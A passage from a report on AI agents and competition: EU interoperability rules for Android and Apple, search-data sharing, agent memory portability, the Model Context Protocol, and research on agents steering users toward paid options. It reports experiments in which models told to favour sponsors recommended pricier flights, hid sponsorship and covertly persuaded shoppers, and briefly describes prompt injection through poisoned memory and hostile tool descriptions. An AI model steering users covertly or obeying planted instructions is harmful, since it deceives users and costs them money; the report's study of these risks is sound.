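Without a certificate, a rival agent could respond to its own wake word and hear the user ask for a hotel in Chicago, but could not operate the booking app. Google must publish draft certification terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. Each assessment may take four weeks. The criteria must be objective and the same for everyone, and Google may not add commercial conditions.

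The Commission says that independent bodies will issue certificates alongside Google, but according to Wolters Kluwer, Google approves those bodies, can revoke a certificate and appoints whoever hears appeals. Google may also suspend an assistant temporarily if it has consistent evidence of practices that could seriously harm users. The decision does not specify how strong that evidence must be. One criterion is that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which honest assessors could easily interpret differently. The commentary concludes that the Commission has given Google back some control over access.

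This criticism is mostly right, though someone needs the power to cut off a hijacked agent within hours, and the company that runs the operating system is best placed to do it. But that company also decides which agents get access, and it competes with their developers. Licensing by a public authority, as in European banking, would take that decision away from a competitor. A cheaper safeguard would be to put Gemini through the same tests as its rivals and publish the results side by side. If Google made the tests too strict, its own agent would fail too.

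Outsiders will find it hard to check how Google behaves in the meantime. The draft required Google to create particular programming interfaces, the documented commands that one program uses to call on another. A rival could have tried each command and complained if it failed. The final decision mostly requires that rivals get the same functions and lets Google choose the method, so the Commission will have to compare how well two agents perform. The draft also required public versions of all Google's progress reports. Google now has to supply a public version of only the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for more. By the time of that report, its engineers will have made most of the important choices.

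### The earlier Apple decision and the missing Siri

The Commission took a harder line with Apple in March 2025. The European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings* describes two decisions, one on nine iPhone features that other companies' watches, headphones and other connected devices need, and one on how Apple must handle requests for access. Under the first, a gatekeeper may not choose which companies benefit or treat others as untrustworthy merely because they are outsiders. Under that decision, it may restrict access to protect the integrity of its system, but not on general grounds of security or privacy.

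Sixteen months later the Commission allowed Google to ask whether a developer keeps up with new AI vulnerabilities, a question about trust. Wolters Kluwer sees a contradiction. The difference in risk probably explains it, since an AI agent could delete a user's email and a faulty pair of headphones couldn't. Still, if Google may certify its rivals, Apple will surely ask for the same right when the Commission considers assistants on the iPhone.

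That dispute has already begun. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), the company offered the Commission an intermediary called the Trusted System Agent. A rival assistant would pass the user's request to this software, which would carry it out without giving the rival direct access to the user's apps. Apple proposed to launch the new Siri in the EU and extend the intermediary to rivals over 18 months. The Commission refused, and Apple kept the new Siri off iPhones and iPads in the EU. EU users can still use it on a Mac, because the Commission has not designated the Mac's operating system under the Act.

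Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products", according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). He said Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, he also said Apple had failed to build a solution that met EU privacy and security standards.

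Apple and the Commission are probably describing the same 18 months. Apple calls the period a gradual introduction, and the Commission calls it an exemption because Siri would have had full access throughout while its rivals waited. During that time, people would have connected their accounts to Siri and taught it their habits, which makes an agent hard to leave. The Commission therefore had good reason to refuse on this point.

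But the outcome also shows a limit of Article 6(7). Because it requires equal treatment, a company can comply by opening a feature to others or by withholding it from its own assistant. Apple chose to withhold, so European iPhone owners got neither the new Siri nor a rival with similar access, and many blamed Brussels. Gruber (2026), a blogger who follows Apple closely, quotes a report that Commission officials received hundreds of emails from angry consumers. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Cook, Apple's chief executive, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, spoke on 30 June. Gruber had seen no progress by mid-August.

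The intermediary deserves more credit than the Commission gave it in public. It would keep a careless developer from copying a user's whole inbox and apply one set of checks to every agent. But a rival could do only what Apple's software understood, and only as well as that software could do it. Apple would also learn what its competitors' users were asking for. Requiring Siri to send its requests through the same intermediary on the same terms would remove much of this objection. Apple has described a system that offers rivals the same features, which is a weaker promise.

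Scott Morton expects Apple to give way once European customers can buy Android phones with a choice of capable agents. She also argues that Apple can't avoid the duty by running Siri on Google's models, because Apple still controls which assistants can use the iPhone's functions. She wants the Commission to investigate the agreement between the two companies separately, because it could leave both main phone systems relying on Gemini. The published terms don't require Apple to exclude other models, so for now this possible reliance on Gemini is a reason to examine the contract, not evidence of harm.

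### Sharing Google's search data

Even an agent that can operate every app on a phone needs to search for things such as hotels. The Commission's second decision of 16 July requires Google to start sharing search data in January 2027. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), Google must share the same data it collects to improve its own search engine, after anonymising them, at a price set by a formula. AI chatbots that offer search are eligible to receive the data. TechCentral.ie's *EU forces Google to open up Android and its search engine* names OpenAI among the possible recipients.

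The American order dates from Judge Mehta's 2025 judgment. It covers part of Google's web index and some records of how users interact with results, but not advertising data. Google must also sell search results to qualifying competitors for a limited period. These results may be worth more to an agent developer than raw data because the developer can use them the same day. To qualify, a company must meet security standards, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to compete in search. The government plaintiffs approve the security standards with advice from a technical committee. In the EU, Google may first assess whether a recipient poses a serious security or privacy risk, which again gives it a say over its competitors.

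Google objects that outsiders could trace the queries back to the people who typed them (Sood, 2026, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*). The Commission responds with a multi-layered anonymisation method, which it can revise after independent testing, and contracts that forbid recipients to reconstruct anyone's search history.

Anonymising the data also makes them less useful. Suppose Google deleted every query that fewer than 50 people had typed. The data would still include "hotels in Chicago", but not a search for a Chicago hotel with a patient hoist near the children's hospital, which could well identify the family that made it. A small engine also needs the most help with such rare searches, because it has no records of them. A strict threshold would leave rivals with records of the easy queries, which they can mostly answer already.

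That trade-off is one reason to expect modest results. Another is the estimate by Allcott and colleagues that sharing Google's data with Bing would barely change Bing's market share, though a much smaller engine would gain more. The benefit for agents is narrower still, because search records show which hotel pages people clicked but not how to complete a booking or whether the guest was satisfied. Developers that want to stop buying search results from Google or Microsoft have the most to gain.

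### Moving an agent's memory

Neither data order covers the information an agent has stored about its user. Users can already move some of it themselves. ChatGPT lets them download an archive of their conversations. Anthropic and Google offer import tools that give the user a prompt to paste into the old assistant, which writes out what it has stored about them. The user then pastes the reply into the new assistant. This method depends on the old assistant's reply being complete, and it moves only what fits in a written summary.

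The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to receive the data they have provided in a machine-readable format. Regulators take this to include records of what a person did, but not conclusions that a company drew from them. Much of the value of an agent's memory is in those conclusions. A user can get back the message "book me the 11 o'clock flight" but not the agent's conclusion that they dislike early mornings. The Digital Markets Act requires continuous access to the data, but only for services that the European Commission has designated, and it is still unclear how far this covers AI assistants.

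A working transfer of user memory would need a common format that shows whether the user stated a preference or the old agent inferred it, and when. The date matters because a note that someone travels with a baby becomes misleading after a year or two. Users should be able to review their memories and delete any of them before the transfer, because a memory that was harmless in one service may be unwelcome in another. Some memories will also concern people who never agreed to the transfer, such as a friend who is ill.

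Attackers can also exploit imported memory. If the old agent stored a line from a malicious email, the new agent may treat that line as something its user wants. The new agent should therefore treat imported memory as information to check, never as instructions.

Accounts and permissions would need a separate solution. An agent usually gets access to an airline account through a digital key issued to that agent alone, and copying the key to another company would be unsafe. The old agent could instead export a list of the connected services and what it was allowed to do with each. The new agent could then ask the user to approve the list and request new keys. It would also need to know about unfinished jobs. Otherwise, both agents might rebook a cancelled flight, or neither might.

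This second part may matter more than the memory. In the earlier example of a user considering a better agent, portable memory cut the cost of switching from $23 to $15. The remaining $15 is the value of an hour spent reconnecting accounts. A list that shortened the hour to ten minutes would save another $12.50, and the user would come out ahead within the first month. Companies would find it easier to agree on a format now than after most people have settled on one agent.

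### What open protocols can and can't do

Part of the access problem is purely technical, and companies have made much progress on that part without a regulator. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in November 2024, is a shared standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. A hotel chain, for example, can run a small program, called a server, that lists the tasks it can do, such as searching for rooms or cancelling a booking, and the information each task needs. Any agent that supports the protocol can read the list and request those tasks. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted the protocol in 2025, and Anthropic has since handed it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, so no single AI company owns it.

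If five agents each needed a custom connection to 200 services, developers would build 1,000 connections. With a shared protocol, each agent and each service needs one implementation, 205 in all. A sixth agent can then use every service whose owner gives it access, without persuading 200 companies to do more work. That reduces the advantage of the agent connected to the most merchants.

But the protocol doesn't oblige anyone to take part. Amazon could run a server that accepts only its own agents, or run no server at all. The protocol also doesn't give agents access to the phone, because the operating system controls the wake word, the contents of the screen and the limits on background activity. Even if an app offered its tasks in a standard form, Google could still decide which agents may call them, so the Commission's decision covers that access too.

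The protocol could let users keep their preferences in an independent store that any agent can read, so they would not lose this memory when they switch agents. The developers of the leading agents have little reason to promote this, and the store would be an attractive target for thieves. The protocol can also carry hostile text, since a malicious server can hide instructions in a tool's description, which the agent reads before the user has approved anything.

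A shared protocol also does not determine which service an agent tries first or recommends. The apps inside ChatGPT use the Model Context Protocol, but OpenAI reviews them and decides which ones to list, so two hotel sites with equally good servers can have very different access to the same agent's users.

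## How an agent can steer its user's choices

An agent that can book any hotel in Chicago still has to pick one, and its controller may gain if it picks a hotel that pays a commission. The agent can steer the user there without lying, and the user may like the hotel. The controller can steer the user at several points in a single booking, and researchers have tested some of these far more than others.

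### Where steering can enter a booking

An agent can first steer its user's choices when it decides which tool to call, before it has looked at any hotel. If it finds a suitable room on the first booking site it tries, it has no need to try another. The Model Context Protocol lets whoever runs the agent decide the order in which it tries tools. Hydari and Muzaffar argue in *Going Headless?* (2026) that the companies behind the tools can't veto a change to that order, though they reason from the economics of platforms and offer no measurements. Advertisers can also use the protocol. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies servers that send agents advertisements the user may never see.

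The agent may then ask a question that sounds helpful but influences the user's choice. "Would you like breakfast included?" leads toward hotel chains that include it, while "What is the most you want to pay?" leads toward cheaper places. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests this kind of influence on simulated shoppers, but acknowledges that they are unreliable stand-ins for people.

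Next the agent reads about hotels, checks which ones it can book, ranks them and describes the best few. A controller could leave out a review site that criticises a partner, drop hotels that lack a technical connection, put the partner first, or describe the partner's rival as "basic". Finally, at the purchase stage, if the user lets the agent book anything under $300 a night without asking, it can book a $280 room when a $210 one would have met the user's needs, and the user finds out from the confirmation email.

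Most of these choices can also have innocent causes, so the reason is rarely clear from the result alone. An agent may call one site first because that site answers fastest, or skip a hotel because the hotel's software keeps failing.

### A formula for small losses

Suppose the agent gives every option a score and picks the highest:

*u + λc*

Here *u* is the option's value to the user minus its price, *c* is the commission the agent's controller earns, and *λ* is the weight the agent puts on its controller's income. When λ is 0, the agent considers only the user's interest, and when λ is 1, it counts a dollar for the controller as much as a dollar for the user.

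Suppose Hotel A is worth $30 to the user and pays no commission, while Hotel B is worth $24 and pays $10. The agent scores each hotel by its value to the user plus λ times the commission. If λ is 0.7, A scores 30 and B scores 24 + 7 = 31, so the agent books B. The controller earns $10 and the user loses $6. The agent picks B whenever λ is above 0.6, which is the user's $6 loss divided by the $10 commission. At 0.7, a $10 commission can offset a loss of at most $7, so a much worse hotel would have to pay a much larger commission to be booked.

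The user is unlikely to notice, because they get a decent hotel and never see A. They could compare two agents, but stays also vary for unrelated reasons, such as the weather or a noisy neighbour. If those reasons typically move the value of a stay by $15 either way, a user would need about 100 stays with each agent to detect a $6 difference reliably, which would take 50 years at four trips a year. The controller, by contrast, sees every user's bookings. With a million such users, it would collect $40 million a year in commissions, while each user would lose $24 a year. An inflated price is easier to catch than a worse room, because anyone can look up the same room on another site.

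Competition between agents limits λ if users can tell how much they are losing. In the earlier example, switching agents cost the user $23, or $15 if the agent's memory could move with them. Someone who books four trips a year and thinks one year ahead would switch if they were losing more than $5.75 a booking, or $3.75 with portable memory. A controller with well-informed users would have to keep their losses below those amounts, so making memory portable would also reduce steering. If users can't see their losses, an agent with λ at 0 gains no customers by being honest, and agents compete on speed, price and other things users can see. Reviewers or consumer groups could reveal the losses by sending the same requests to several agents.

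Commissions can also pay for something the user wants. A loss of $24 a year is much less than the $240 a year for a $20 monthly subscription, so a user who knew the terms might sensibly choose a free agent that steers a little.

### Sources consulted and sources cited

The Autorité de la concurrence examined what agents read before they recommend anything. Between 20 and 30 May 2026, it asked ChatGPT and Gemini 550 questions each. Of these, 350 were phrased as a wish to buy electronics or household appliances, or to book transport or a hotel. The other 200 followed up on the electronics and appliance questions by asking for specific offers with prices. Both agents had to search the web, and the authority recorded the sites they consulted.

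Over the first 350 questions, ChatGPT consulted the discussion forum Reddit 306 times and cited it twice. It consulted Wikipedia 112 times and cited it seven times. It more often cited the gadget review site TechRadar (27 citations from 80 consultations) and the rail ticket seller SNCF Connect (27 citations from 39 consultations). On questions about prices, it relied more on shops, consulting the retailers Darty, Fnac and Boulanger 168 times in all and citing them 135 times. It consulted Reddit 171 times on these questions but never cited it.

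Gemini's answers in the test had no in-text citations, so the authority could make this comparison only for ChatGPT. Gemini also read different sites. It started most often with YouTube and the retailer Cdiscount, and it consulted the price-comparison site Idealo 174 times over the 200 requests for offers. The choice of agent therefore strongly influenced which sellers and reviewers could reach the user. Some of this influence was accidental. For example, ChatGPT often turned a French question into an English search, which brought in more English-language sites.

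Because of the gap between consulting and citing, a user can't work out from the citations what the agent read. The gap doesn't prove concealment, since ChatGPT may have opened an uncited Reddit thread and found nothing useful. But the thread may also have settled the answer, and the counts don't show which happened.

The authority says that its test results have no statistical significance and cannot be treated as findings. It also tested both agents through their developer interfaces, and the consumer versions may behave differently. Gemini's website seems to draw on more of Google's own services. If Google favoured those services, the effect would most likely appear in the consumer version, which the authority didn't test.

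### Position, badges and descriptions

The order of search results strongly affects what people click, even when nothing else changes. For *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt built a browser extension that randomly either left search results alone or rearranged them, for example by swapping the first two. More than 80 people used it for about 57,000 searches over five months. On Google, the top result lost 42% of its clicks when it moved down one place and more than half when it moved down two. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, the loss was 66%.

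Few people took part, but each search was randomized separately, so differences in the quality of the results can't explain the gap. The test was modelled on the EU's Google Shopping case, in which Google pushed rival comparison services down the page and displayed its own in prominent boxes.

An AI answer shows people even less of the ranking. PPC Land reports that Google's AI summaries cut clicks to outside websites by 39.8% in a randomised experiment with more than a thousand Chrome users.

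Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested whether the order of products on a page affects which one an AI agent buys. Their mock shop displayed eight products in two rows of four, based on real Amazon listings. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy one product for a typical person, and randomly varied the positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges.

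All three models preferred the top row. Moving a product from the bottom right corner, where Claude picked it 4.5% of the time, to the middle of the top row made Claude pick it about five times as often. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the left-hand column, while Gemini leaned to the right. The models still preferred certain positions when they received a plain ranked list instead of a page, and telling them to ignore position barely reduced this preference.

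The badges also mattered. For a product that a model would otherwise pick 10% of the time, the estimated chance changed as follows.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 points higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The models slightly penalized products openly labeled as advertisements and strongly favored those the shop endorsed. A seller would still gain from paying for a place in the top row, since for Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product there from the bottom row offset roughly a doubling of its price. The shop has the power in this experiment because it assigns the positions and badges. A company that runs both a shop and an agent would have power over both the listings and the agent that chooses among them.

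Sellers have some influence too. The economists had another AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. Sales didn't change measurably in three-quarters of the cases, but the average gain was 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the model. One phone case gained 23.6 points with Gemini.

Some of the models' errors benefited nobody. When one listing was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from listings in the bottom row to those in the top row. A seller whose sales collapsed after the update might have suspected a secret deal. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the experiment is more useful for showing which kinds of bias to look for than for estimating how large they are now.

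### Favourite brands without payment

Training also biases the recommendations of language models. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) finds that they recommend well-known brands more often than others. When a user asked for the best moisturiser, for example, ChatGPT put CeraVe first. An independent hotel would face the same disadvantage against a chain, even if the agent's controller had no deal with either.

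Fame does not fully explain which brands models choose. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) compares the brand that models name in a category with the brand they pick when they have to choose. The most common answer changed in 26 of 42 categories, for example from Nike to Brooks, from Delta to Singapore Airlines and from WhatsApp to Signal. The models also largely agreed on the new brand, so a company that one agent overlooks may do no better with another.

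The same study offers mixed evidence on whether models favour their own makers. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15%. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome less often than other companies' models did. Anthropic may have trained its models to promote Claude, or the models may know more about Claude than about its rivals, and the figures don't show which explanation is right.

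Web access doesn't necessarily correct these preferences. In a spot check of 42 categories, Claude Opus 5.5 could have searched the web before each choice but never did.

### Models told to favour a sponsor

A controller that wanted to steer users' choices could simply tell the model to. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as a travel assistant on a booking site. Hidden instructions suggested, but did not require, that the models favour certain airlines. Each model had two flights to choose from, and the sponsor's flight cost almost twice as much as the other.

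Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsor's flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

In another test, the user had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Many models brought up the sponsor's flight anyway, and GPT-5.1 did so in up to 94% of trials. None misstated the price, the duration or the number of stops. But when they mentioned the sponsor's flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Sponsorship can therefore influence a conversation without the model saying anything false.

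Wu and colleagues also fitted a formula much like the one above, with separate weights for the user's benefit and the company's income. Most models took account of the user's benefit, but few responded consistently to the size of the commission. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, found the same pattern when they repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the share of sponsored recommendations by seven percentage points at most, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased that share by almost 80 points.

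These models seem to have given any sponsor a fixed bonus, then checked whether the user could afford the fare. That is worse for users than the formula with λ at 0.7. In the repeated test, the sponsor's flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the alternative $500 to $700, a difference of about $750. Even a 20% commission on a $1,350 ticket is $270. An agent that weighed the commission against the user's loss would need a λ of almost 2.8 to recommend the expensive flight. A vague instruction can cost the user far more than the controller earns.

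The controller also can't rely on the instruction. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to consider only the customer's interests, it recommended the sponsor more often in most versions of the test, sometimes more than 90% of the time.

Users could defend themselves easily in this setting. Maier and colleagues ran the flight test on ten models with freely available weights, which recommended the sponsor 46.9% of the time. When they added a sentence to the user's request asking for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight, the rate fell to 1.0%. They credit the table in the study's title, but the sentence also told the model to choose by price, and asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table lowered the rate almost as much, to 2.4%. The defence works only if the model can see the cheaper flight, so it would fail if the booking tool returned only sponsors'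 flights.

Maier's team expects comparison services to limit steering in the long run, as they did for airfares. A traveller who can check a price for a fraction of a cent won't overpay by much more than that because of a biased recommendation. This argument is strong for prices and for people who check them, but weaker for differences in quality, standing instructions that nobody reviews, and comparison services that earn commissions themselves.

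In the same study, researchers told models to promote payday lenders, then had a user in financial trouble ask for help. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mentioned payday loans in all 200 trials, and the ten other models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts come from a keyword search, which a manual check suggested rarely mistook a warning for a promotion. The flight results depend more on how the answers were graded. Three AI graders judged the same 1,000 answers and put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71%.

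### Whether shoppers notice

Tests on models can't show whether people follow the advice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, recruited 2,012 regular eBook readers and had each choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Afterwards the researchers asked whether the system had favoured any books, and which. Anyone who noticed nothing scored zero for accuracy.

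| What the shopper used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

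Placing sponsored books first made little difference, leaving the share of people who chose one close to the 20% expected by chance. Position has a large effect on Google clicks, but a searcher usually wants the first adequate answer, whereas a reader choosing a novel has a reason to browse. What the chatbot said did influence people's choices. Only 22.3% of those who used the openly persuasive version reported any bias. The labels and the warning made people better at spotting promoted books, but the fall in the share who chose one, from 61.2% to 55.5%, could be due to chance.

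Much of the chatbots' steering consisted of making the alternatives less appealing. They added caveats to unsponsored books or described them briefly and flatly, while their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Users chose sponsored books more often in conversations with more of these tactics, but this is a correlation because the researchers didn't control which tactics the models used.

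The experiment shows that a chatbot can redirect choices, but not that the shoppers lost anything. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so these books were no worse on average than the rest. They also offered everyone $1 in place of the chosen book, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. That test is weak, because most people preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, which suggests they didn't care much about their choice. People may resist more when they are paying for a holiday. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion and by 1.2 points among those who had used the search page.

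*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that 49% of users could not detect product advertisements woven into AI answers. It also notes that an agent can influence what a user does next as well as which product they choose, and that helpful guidance is then hard to tell from promotion.

### Testing agents that people already use

No published experiment has shown a deployed agent secretly steering its users for pay. In the flight and book studies, the researchers themselves wrote the instructions to favour sponsors. The Autorité de la concurrence lists the influence of partnerships and advertising on answers as a risk to competition but doesn't report finding any such influence.

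The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders would find such steering hard to detect. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) notes that regulators have no clear way to verify compliance when answers differ between users and sessions. Repeated testing solves part of this problem. A tester would need about 1,600 requests from each of two groups of users to reliably detect that an agent recommends a hotel 55% of the time to one group and 50% to the other, which is a modest number for a regulator.

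Finding out why an agent favours its partners is harder, because they tend to be large, famous chains, which models may favour without any payment. A tester could compare an agent's recommendations before and after a commission starts or stops. If a hotel's share of recommendations jumped in the week it began to pay, while similar hotels stayed level, the payment would be the likely reason. The comparison with similar hotels is essential because a routine model update can also move sales overnight. But commission contracts are usually secret, so only the companies, or an authority that can demand documents, would know the dates.

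### Platforms and sellers that learn to exploit an agent

Users can be harmed even if the agent's controller doesn't intend it. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a shopping platform and six sellers that learn by trial and error what is profitable. The platform decides how much its ranking depends on sellers' payments, which products get a badge and whether to display a decoy that makes another product look good. The sellers decide how much to embellish their descriptions and how much to bid for a high ranking. The shopping agent doesn't learn, and is a formula with biases that roughly match the published measurements, including those from the mock shop.

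Compared with a market that ranked products by quality, consumers' benefit fell by 27.0% when only the platform learned and rose by 9.6% when only the sellers learned. It fell by 37.1% when both learned, more than twice the 17.4% fall that the separate effects would suggest. Better sellers in the simulation earn more on each sale and can afford more polished descriptions. This polish helps good products win as long as the platform ranks by quality, but weak sellers can buy the top places once the platform sells them. The worst seller's chance of making a sale rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

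The platform and the sellers never communicate in the simulation, so a competition authority looking for an agreement would find none. But the size of the harm depends heavily on the agent's preference for whichever product comes first, which on its own produced a loss of 29.4%. A developer competing for users would have a reason to reduce that bias, and could probably do so by having the model choose several times from the same products in shuffled order and taking the most frequent pick. The simulation doesn't include this kind of correction, so it is best read as a warning about agents that nobody maintains.

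### When agents lower prices

Agents may also make markets work better. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a shop that stocks two of three products, while another seller offers the third. Without AI, shoppers compare only the two in the shop and give too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out. An AI assistant looks at all three and recommends the best two for that shopper. An AI agent picks the best one, and the shopper only approves the purchase.

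If the shop stocks the best and the cheapest products, the agent lowers the prices of both, because they now compete with the middle one. In this case, the agent can leave consumers as a group better off and also raise the shop's profit, provided that the products differ enough in quality and the middle one is not too close to the best.

The effect on prices can reverse if the shop sells different products. If it sells the best and the middle product, an assistant can raise the prices of both. The assistant shows the middle product beside the best one to some shoppers and beside the cheapest to others, but the middle product's seller charges everyone the same price. Cutting that price to win over thrifty shoppers would also reduce what the seller earns from the rest, so the seller may decide not to compete for the thrifty ones.

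An honest ranking can leave a shopper worse off. In an invented example, the best product is worth $100 to a shopper and costs $60, a gain of $40. With an assistant, its price falls to $57, but it appears beside a middling product worth $80 that costs $42. The price difference stands out more than the quality difference, so the shopper takes the middling product and gains $38. An agent that chose for the shopper would have bought the better one, for a gain of $43.

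The model assumes that the AI knows each shopper's preferences and ranks products only by their value to that shopper, so λ, the weight on commissions, is 0. If commissions also affect the ranking, a seller may do better to pay a higher commission than to cut its price. Suppose a hotel charges all its guests the same price and gets 20% of them through one agent. Cutting the price by $1 costs the hotel as much as paying the agent's controller $5 more for each of the agent's bookings. The price cut adds 1 to the hotel's score. If λ is 0.7, the extra commission adds 3.5, so the hotel will pay the commission instead of cutting its price. If λ is 0.1, the commission adds only 0.5, so the hotel does better to cut the price, which benefits every guest, including those who don't use an agent.

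## Rules on paid placement and self-preferencing inside agents

If a hotel can win more bookings by paying an agent's controller than by cutting its price, it will pay the controller. Rules on paid placement are meant to prevent such payments. Rules on self-preferencing cover the related case in which the controller owns a service the agent recommends. The effect of either kind of rule would depend on how agent companies earn money.

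### Subscriptions, advertising and commissions

Subscriptions currently pay for Dots. The agents need a lot of computing power, and OpenAI cited improved efficiency when it opened them to a cheaper plan (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). ChatGPT as a whole had nearly 100 million paying users at the end of September (Inquisitr, *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users*, 2026), but 1.2 billion people use it every week, so more than nine in ten pay nothing.

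OpenAI increasingly earns money from those people through advertising. In 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) attributes his change of mind to internal documents that projected a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026. The company began testing ads in the US on 9 February, at $60 per thousand views with a minimum commitment of $200,000, according to PPC Land. By late August the ads were earning money at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

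Ads in ChatGPT appear below the answers with a "sponsored" label. OpenAI matches them to the conversation and, if the user allows it, to past chats. When it began testing the ads, the company planned to show the most relevant one first if several advertisers qualified, according to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By October a custom language model was interpreting the conversation, running an auction and placing the ads, as Osmundson (2026) describes in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*.

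ChatGPT shows ads only on its Free plan and its $8-a-month Go plan. Someone who asks the free version for a Chicago hotel may see a sponsored hotel under the answer. Dots require a more expensive plan, which has no ads. The conflict would be sharper if OpenAI offered Dots to free users and paid for them with ads.

Commissions are another possible source of income. OpenAI's earlier Instant Checkout charged merchants a fee, but the company takes no cut of purchases through ChatGPT Wallet for now, according to a CNBC report cited in *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants Muse to earn money from transaction fees as well as subscriptions (Sunny K S, *Meta's Muse AI*), and he expects it to make more money per user than Meta's apps do (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*).

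Perplexity started testing ads in 2024 but had decided by early 2026 to drop them, because its executives feared that users would stop trusting the answers. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads and advertisers' influence, but left itself room to change course if it explained why. Google sells ads in AI Mode and in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Amazon shows sponsored products in its shopping assistant. In most countries, Meta uses people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, so a company can earn advertising money from an assistant without showing ads in it.

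### How OpenAI's advertising promises have changed

In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026), OpenAI promised that ads would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that users would always have a way to avoid ads. Users of the Free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

OpenAI has since loosened some of the details. In January it planned to keep ads away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health. The November version of its *Ad policies* (2026) narrows the health restriction to conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user or someone close to them. It allows approved US advertisers to promote health insurance, medical tests, credit cards and personal loans. It also bars ads from conversations that reveal serious financial hardship, so people in the greatest difficulty should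 not see the loan ads. But automated systems do most of the checking, so this depends on software recognising hardship from what people write.

OpenAI still promises that ads won't influence ChatGPT's answers, but new ad formats make that promise less informative. In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks an ad talk to an agent sponsored by the advertiser, according to its *Reimagining advertising with AI*. ChatGPT's own answer can stay independent while the user gets most of their information about a hotel from an agent the hotel sponsors.

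### Four rules applied to one booking

In the earlier example, Hotel A is worth $30 to the user and pays nothing, while Hotel B is worth $24 and pays the controller $10. An agent that gives enough weight to its controller's income books B. Four rules would change this booking as follows.

| Rule | Result | What the rule could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban on paid placement | The agent books A, because B can't pay | The controller favours a booking site it owns |
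| Labels on sponsored results | The agent offers B with a label | The user ignores the label or never sees it |
| Separation of ranking from payment | The agent books A but may show an ad for B | Payments influence the model through its training |
| Duty of loyalty | The agent books A even if the controller owns B | People disagree about what is best for the user |

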